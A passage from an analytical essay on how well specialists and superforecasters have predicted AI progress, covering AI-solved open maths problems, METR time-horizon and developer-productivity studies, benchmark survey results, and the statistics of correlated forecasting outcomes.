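The sharpest break from past trends so far was in mathematics. Djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been resolved. Thirty-two were resolved in the six months before December 2026, more than in the entire period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a full year was four.

Before this, a careful forecaster would have started from the base rate, which measured how fast people solved problems. It was a poor guide because people were no longer doing most of the solving. The forecaster would have correctly calculated that even the record pace of four solutions a year would bring an average of two in six months. If problems were solved independently at that rate, the chance of ten or more in six months would be about 1 in 20,000, and 32 would be practically impossible.

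Many mathematicians were also unprepared, despite their deeper knowledge. On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects responses from the following days. Tim Santens had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer was stunned to find a technique from his own work in the solutions to two problems that seemed to him as different as could be. He knew the technique extremely well, but not where else it would work.

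Two weeks before the release, the mathematician Antonio Auffinger (2026) wrote in *Open problems, open mathematics* that nobody in the field could predict where it would be in two years, or even three months. He was right to doubt the old cues. How long a problem had gone unsolved, and how many good mathematicians had tried it, used to be strong evidence of whether it would be solved soon.

AI researchers had better cues. By mid-2025, models had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Computers can also check many mathematical answers, which makes mathematics suitable for reinforcement learning. These were good reasons to expect rapid progress, but they did not show that models would advance from school competitions to the most famous open problems in little more than a year.

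Even in mathematics, a forecasting question needs careful wording. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 results were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The answer to a question about what share of the 4,000 problems the model would solve would therefore be about 6% counting only full solutions and about 8% including special cases. Counterexamples made up 21% of the results. They settle a problem by showing that a conjecture is false, so they wouldn't count in a question about how many conjectures AI would *prove*.

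### Does rapid progress help experts learn?

Rapid AI progress lets forecasters check their predictions more often. METR added more than twenty models to its chart between March 2025 and May 2026, while a political scientist might see one national election in that time. A researcher who compares two methods every week can collect dozens of results in a year. If people can learn about AI from experience, those in this position should learn quickly.

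But rapid progress also makes cues go out of date, so learning a cue depends on how many cases a person sees before it changes. By the earlier calculation, it takes about 47 cases to detect a cue that correlates 0.4 with the outcome. A researcher who gets one result a week needs 11 months, which may be soon enough if the cue stays useful for two years. Someone who forecasts the score of each leading model gets perhaps twenty results a year and needs more than two years. Between 2024 and late 2026, the time horizon's doubling time fell from about 185 days to about 110, so a cue learned from the earliest models might no longer apply.

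Even twenty models provide less evidence than twenty unrelated cases would. Companies copy one another's methods, so their models tend to improve together and may all depart from a trend for the same reason.

Cotra's forecasts show how quickly a sensible estimate can become outdated. In January 2026, the best model had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Because progress might have sped up, she raised her median forecast to 24 hours. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours the next month, and by early March she expected more than 100 hours by December. METR's November estimate of about a working week (roughly 40 hours) falls between her two forecasts, though METR used a longer set of tasks.

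A forecaster can therefore err by trusting the long-run trend and being slow to notice a change, or by treating each surprising model as a new trend and reacting to chance and measurement error. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, accepted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year but predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large share of compute spending. The November estimate still showed growth of about tenfold a year, but the slowdown may yet come, because companies can't keep increasing reinforcement learning's share forever.

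When a question has no resolved cases, forecasters can learn only from evidence that appears before it resolves. Less than three months before METR published its estimate for Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues made forecasts using a detailed model of AI progress. Even the most aggressive version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that, by November 2026, AI would be making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland and colleagues later calculated that AI was speeding up progress by that much. They concluded that AI able to replace a company's best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, whereas the most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

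The forecasters were right to change their minds after such a surprise, but METR's report was heavily redacted and its range was wide, so the size of the change is hard to justify. Several of their simpler extrapolations also pointed to 2027 or 2028, but some of these relied on the same company reports of how much AI was helping staff. If those reports exaggerate, several of the forecasts will be too early for the same reason. Nobody can tell whether the revised forecast is better than the old one until the event happens or the deadline passes.

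There is also no agreed scale for measuring progress towards human-level ability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that people can't say whether AI is improving exponentially without a measure on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement. Benchmark scores and time horizons lack this property, unlike degrees on a thermometer. Two specialists can therefore accept every published result and still disagree about whether AI is halfway to human-level ability.

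### Predicting what AI does to society

People who build AI models often also forecast AI's effects on jobs, politics and relationships. Building models and forecasting these effects may be separate skills. Fractionated expertise, meaning skill at only some of a profession's tasks, is common in other fields, and AI researchers get far more practice at predicting training runs than at predicting labour markets.

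Hiring is a good example. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of new hires at 15 leading technology companies would have no more than a year's experience. The share was about 7%, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some forecasters thought it would stay low because companies could use AI tools in place of junior staff, while others pointed to the wider economy. An AI researcher may know more than an economist about what the tools will be able to do, but less about how companies hire during a slowdown.

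Knowledge of AI is still an advantage in forecasting effects that depend closely on what models can do. Someone who correctly expects AI to handle week-long programming tasks has good reason to expect changes in software companies before most people do. The advantage weakens as the effects depend more on prices, laws and habits. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Even someone who had predicted the models' abilities perfectly would have needed to know about incomes, internet access and languages to predict that difference.

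## What do resolved AI forecasts show about specialists?

The AI forecasts that have resolved so far don't fit the idea that quick feedback is enough to make good forecasters, which predicts that specialists would do best on questions that resolve within days and worst on those that take years. Panels of language researchers did no better than chance at picking the stronger of two methods in their own field, while a mostly junior crowd came close on several benchmark scores a year ahead.

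### Which method works better?

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave AI researchers descriptions of pairs of methods that had been compared in the same conference paper, with the results left out. They asked which method in each pair had done better on more benchmarks.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, judged 45 pairs in panels of five. Each panel covered one topic, such as reasoning or alignment, and 68% of the researchers had published on their panel's topic. They spent about nine minutes on each pair, and each panel's answer was the majority view. Wen and colleagues compared the panels with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that they had *fine-tuned*, or trained further, on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners. The model could also search older papers.

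| | Correct answers on 45 pairs |
|---|---|
| Majority of each panel | 22 (48.9%) |
| Best researcher on each topic | 27 (60.0%) |
| Fine-tuned model | 29 (64.4%) |

The scores in the middle row may reflect luck rather than talent, because Wen and colleagues identified the best researchers from their scores on the same pairs. If five people guessed on nine pairs by tossing coins, the best of them would get about 69% right on average. The researchers also agreed with their own panel's majority only 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people tossing coins, so they apparently shared few beliefs about what works.

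With only 45 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the model's lead could be luck and the researchers may have modest skill. Those pairs were also unusually hard. The model was right on 77% of the full test set of 1,585 pairs, and the researchers might have done better on that set too.

The model's 77% accuracy is more informative than its comparison with the panels because it shows that the written descriptions contain valid cues to which method will win. Wen and colleagues found that this accuracy depended little on whether the newer or the older method had won, so the model must have learned cues other than novelty, which is an obvious one because papers seldom introduce a method that loses to an old one.

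If the cues are there, low validity can't be the main reason the researchers did badly. A better explanation is that they had little chance to learn the cues. A researcher who compares two methods every week would need 115 years to see 6,000 results, and researchers learn mainly from methods they have built themselves. They may even have learned a false cue, since mathematical complexity often misled them on pairs where the more complex method had lost.

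Reading a great deal was not enough for the models either. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 was right 51.9% of the time, and OpenAI's o3 did about the same or slightly better. Wen and colleagues asked each question twice with the order of the methods swapped and marked inconsistent answers wrong, so guessing at random each time would have scored only 25%. Fine-tuning added 25 points, which suggests the models needed practice with known outcomes.

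Published papers are a filtered sample, so Wen and colleagues also tested the model on 33 pairs from unpublished projects, on which researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each. The model was right about 21 of the pairs (63.6%), too few to rule out luck.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) repeated the exercise with 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. A small model reached 77.1% after fine-tuning, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 61.1% without it. In the main test, though, the training pairs were about as recent as the test pairs, so the model was predicting hidden results more than future ones. These figures add to the evidence that the cues can be learned, but they compare only models, so they are not evidence that researchers have failed to learn them.

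The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study were also judging other people's methods from a summary. Someone about to run an experiment has usually seen the code and some trial results, and may predict much better.

### How much time does AI save?

Software developers see the results of their work within hours. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial in which METR tested what developers and outside experts had learned about AI tools. Sixteen developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For nearly every task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. Before each random assignment, the developers predicted how long the task would take with and without AI.

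Becker and colleagues also gave 54 machine-learning experts and 34 economists a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict the overall effect. The table shows what each answer would mean for a task that takes two hours without AI.

| | Effect of AI on time taken | Time for a two-hour task |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 73 minutes |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 74 minutes |
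| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 91 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 96 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 143 minutes |

A forecast that AI would make no difference would have been off by 19 percentage points. The developers were off by 43 points and the machine-learning experts by 57. Knowing how the models work gave the machine-learning experts no visible advantage over the economists.

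The experts' forecasts were fairly reasonable given earlier research. Two previous experiments had found that AI cut the time for programming tasks by 21% and 56%, and the experts' average was about halfway between. But those experiments used artificial tasks, one of them very basic, while the projects in METR's trial had more than a million lines of code on average and strict standards. The experts may therefore have used a base rate from the wrong group of cases. They also had little reason to work hard at the answer. Most could earn up to $50, and an error of 0.2 in the predicted ratio of times would have cost them only $2.

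The developers' mistake is harder to excuse, because they knew the projects and used the tools. Their expertise was fractionated even within a single set of forecasts, since they were good at the closely related task of predicting how long each job would take. Those predictions correlated 0.64 with the actual times when they could use AI and 0.59 when they couldn't.

The difference probably lies in the feedback. Developers learn how long each job took, with or without AI, but never how long the same job would have taken the other way. Hiring managers have the same problem because they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. After weeks of working both with and without AI, the developers still believed that it had saved them 20% of their time.

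The size of the slowdown is uncertain because it depends on which average one uses. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) reanalysed the 246 tasks in October 2026 and found that AI added about 19% to the time for a typical task but about 24% to the total hours. The raw difference in hours was 34%, partly because the tasks on which developers could use AI happened to be longer.

Lijo used a method suited to so few developers and got a 95% interval for the 19% figure that runs from 0.2% less time to 42% more, so AI may have had no effect. But none of the intervals comes close to 38% less time, so the experts were wrong whichever one is used. Each task was done only once, so the data can't show how often AI helped. It could have saved time on as few as 3% of tasks or as many as 82%.

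METR (2026) published results from a second experiment in February 2026, with newer tools and 57 developers. For the ten who had taken part in the first trial, AI now appeared to reduce their time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these numbers unreliable and thinks the true savings were probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The experts may therefore have been wrong about the tools of early 2025 but more accurate about those available a year later. This is becoming harder to test, because a fair comparison needs people who are willing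 to work without AI.

### Benchmarks and revenue a year ahead

Forecasters predicting benchmark scores a year ahead get slower feedback, but they can see a trend and the outcome is fairly clear. At the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, began a survey asking its readers to predict several measures for the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers of the 421 respondents. About 73% had professional or academic experience in AI, but four fifths of those had five years or less. The respondents were better informed than the public, but few were leading specialists, and the survey had no separate group of generalists to compare them with.

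The starting values in the table include scores from OpenAI's o3. OpenAI announced o3 around the time the survey began, and the organisers updated the reference figures several weeks in.

| | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: software fixes | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
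| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly rate of revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast beat a no-change forecast on all five benchmarks and was nearly exact on two. Trend extrapolation would have been a harder test, because most people expected scores to keep rising. Some forecasters who explained their low Cybench predictions don't seem to have extrapolated the trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it might draw attention to how their models could help hackers.

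Two of the results depend on how they were measured. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecasters' error from about 6 points to about 13. The RE-Bench result comes from a model that attempted only five of the seven problems, and a stronger model might have scored higher.

Forecasters expected revenue to more than triple, but the actual figure was nearly twice their forecast. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave OpenAI's revenue as of August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true combined figure for the end of that year at around $6.4 billion. Applying the forecasters' growth rate to that number gives about $22 billion, which removes roughly 40% of the error. An accountant at one of the companies would have avoided that part of the error by starting from the right number. The rest came from underestimating growth, which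 was almost fivefold.

By contrast, they expected far too much change in public concern, and a forecast of no change would have been much closer. Knowing about AI seems to have helped people more in predicting what models could do than in predicting how the public would react.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings, which gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three outcomes are too few to judge the forecasters by, especially when one company decides all of them. But in their reasoning about weapons, many forecasters doubted that models could invent new threats and paid too little attention to the chance that models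 would help people with only basic training.

People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task before 2030 made bolder forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. They could disagree about the future and still be equally accurate partly because some people expect benchmark scores to rise fast but doubt that the scores mean much, so a year of results can't settle the disagreement.

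### Three years ahead: specialists against superforecasters

In 2022, specialists and superforecasters answered the same questions in a forecasting tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 people took part between June and October, and 38 of the questions had resolved by mid-2025. The forecasters had no earlier three-year AI forecasts to learn from, and the trends were about to change. OpenAI released ChatGPT the month after the tournament ended.

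The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three were about benchmark scores, and the fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
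|---|---|---|
| MATH: competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU: exam questions in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY: understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts were less wrong on every question, but neither group did well. Scoring each outcome as a yes-or-no event gives the experts' average probabilities a Brier score of 0.58 and the superforecasters' 0.82, where lower is better. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25.

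Over all 38 questions, which also covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Experts and superforecasters were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

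Yet individual experts and superforecasters were less accurate than both a no-change forecast and trend extrapolation, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change forecast would have done poorly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply, so the overall result doesn't mean that a simple rule would have beaten specialists on AI. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but there was only weak evidence that the median beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

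The tournament's organisers had hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose views of the distant future to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters about long-term threats, especially AI. Four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, barely changed either group's views. People's accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so it hasn't done much to show which group to trust.

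### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution of each of seven famous problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked a panel of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organisations whether AI would solve one of these problems or substantially help to solve one. The median expert gave a 60% chance that this would happen by the end of 2040. A quarter of the panel put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%.

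The median forecasts for the end of 2030 were much lower, at 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters in Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter. It requires the AI to work independently and the result to be published in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters were more cautious still, with a median date of December 2035.

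The mathematics took far less time. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day. Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

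However, the panel's question has not resolved, because a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The 2027 version of the question will almost certainly resolve "no", although AI had helped to solve two of the problems by the end of 2026. Someone who predicted the mathematics correctly but overlooked the rules would have given that question a high probability and scored badly.

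The rules also make the 20% for 2030 hard to interpret. The Clay Institute recognised the only earlier solution, of the Poincaré conjecture, seven years after its publication. A forecaster could have expected a solution in 2027 and still doubted that the institute would recognise it by 2030. This delay matters much less for 2040. The median expert's 60% was not a confident prediction, since it left a 40% chance that AI would not have helped produce a recognised solution to any of these problems within fifteen years. The solutions were surprising because they came so early in that period.

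One superforecaster, Dan Mayland, gave 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. His 2027 figure was so low because he had read the Clay Institute's rules. His 2030 figure was so high mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said in early 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports suggested that it was the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI solved it about twenty months later. Mayland had no special knowledge of mathematics, but he had to decide how far to believe someone with private information, and he seems to have believed Hassabis more than most of the panel did.

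The experts' and superforecasters' medians were almost identical, so this question won't show which group forecasts AI better, however it resolves. The computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists on the panel also gave similar answers to other questions. As in METR's trial, people who knew more about the technology did not make very different forecasts.

### When one surprise counts four times

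The specialists did better on all four of the tournament's AI questions. How strongly this shows that specialists forecast better depends on whether the outcomes were separate events.

If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the experts' probabilities would give a 0.2% chance that all four would happen, and multiplying the superforecasters' would give 0.003%. The results would then be about 65 times as likely under the experts' view of AI, which would be a good reason to prefer it.

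But the four outcomes were not independent. The same advances in language models raised scores on mathematics, exams and reading, and two of the four questions were about competition mathematics. If fast AI progress decided all four, they should count as one surprise. The experts' probability on any single question was only two to four times the superforecasters', so the evidence for the experts would be closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

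Most real cases lie between these extremes. If every pair of outcomes has the same correlation ρ, then n questions are worth about as much as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Four questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much information as 1.6 independent questions. At a correlation of 0.8, four questions are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred to only about 1.25, so adding more benchmarks hardly helps if the same advance moves them all.

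When the outcomes of forecasting questions are correlated, a forecaster can look skilled just because their general optimism or pessimism happened to be right. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about how one benchmark differs from another. The optimist gives each of four AI milestones a 60% chance, and the pessimist gives each 40%. If the milestones were independent and each had a 50% chance, the optimist would do better on all four about one time in sixteen. If they all happen or all fail together, the optimist does better on all four half the time, and the pessimist does the other half.

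The four AI questions all resolved in the bullish direction, so the most bullish forecaster automatically got the best score. The five cancer experiments had the same flaw in the opposite direction, because all of them failed to replicate.

On the tournament's climate questions, technology progressed more slowly than either group expected. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to be removing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected faster technical progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, and were more accurate only in AI, where progress was fast.

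So the specialists' lead on AI might reflect a general optimism about technology in their own field rather than better knowledge of it. The machine-learning experts in METR's trial were also optimistic, and their optimism made their forecasts less accurate. But the specialists may well have had good reasons to expect more of language models in 2022, and odds of 3 to 1 are still evidence. We can't tell from the four questions whether their beliefs were well founded or they were optimists who happened to be right.

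A set of questions reveals more about expertise when general optimism about AI doesn't help on all of them. The AI Digest's forecasters were 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 20 points too low on Cybench. More optimism would have improved the Cybench forecast but worsened the SWE-bench one, so getting both right required knowing something about the two benchmarks. Asking which of two milestones AI will reach first has a similar advantage, because general optimism raises the probability of both.

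More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts' Brier score on the question will be better by about 0.15, and if he doesn't, the superforecasters' will be better by 0.008. Nineteen questions like this would have to resolve "no" to offset one "yes". But a "yes" would probably have the same cause as the surprises of 2025, so it would be weaker evidence for specialists than the scores suggest.
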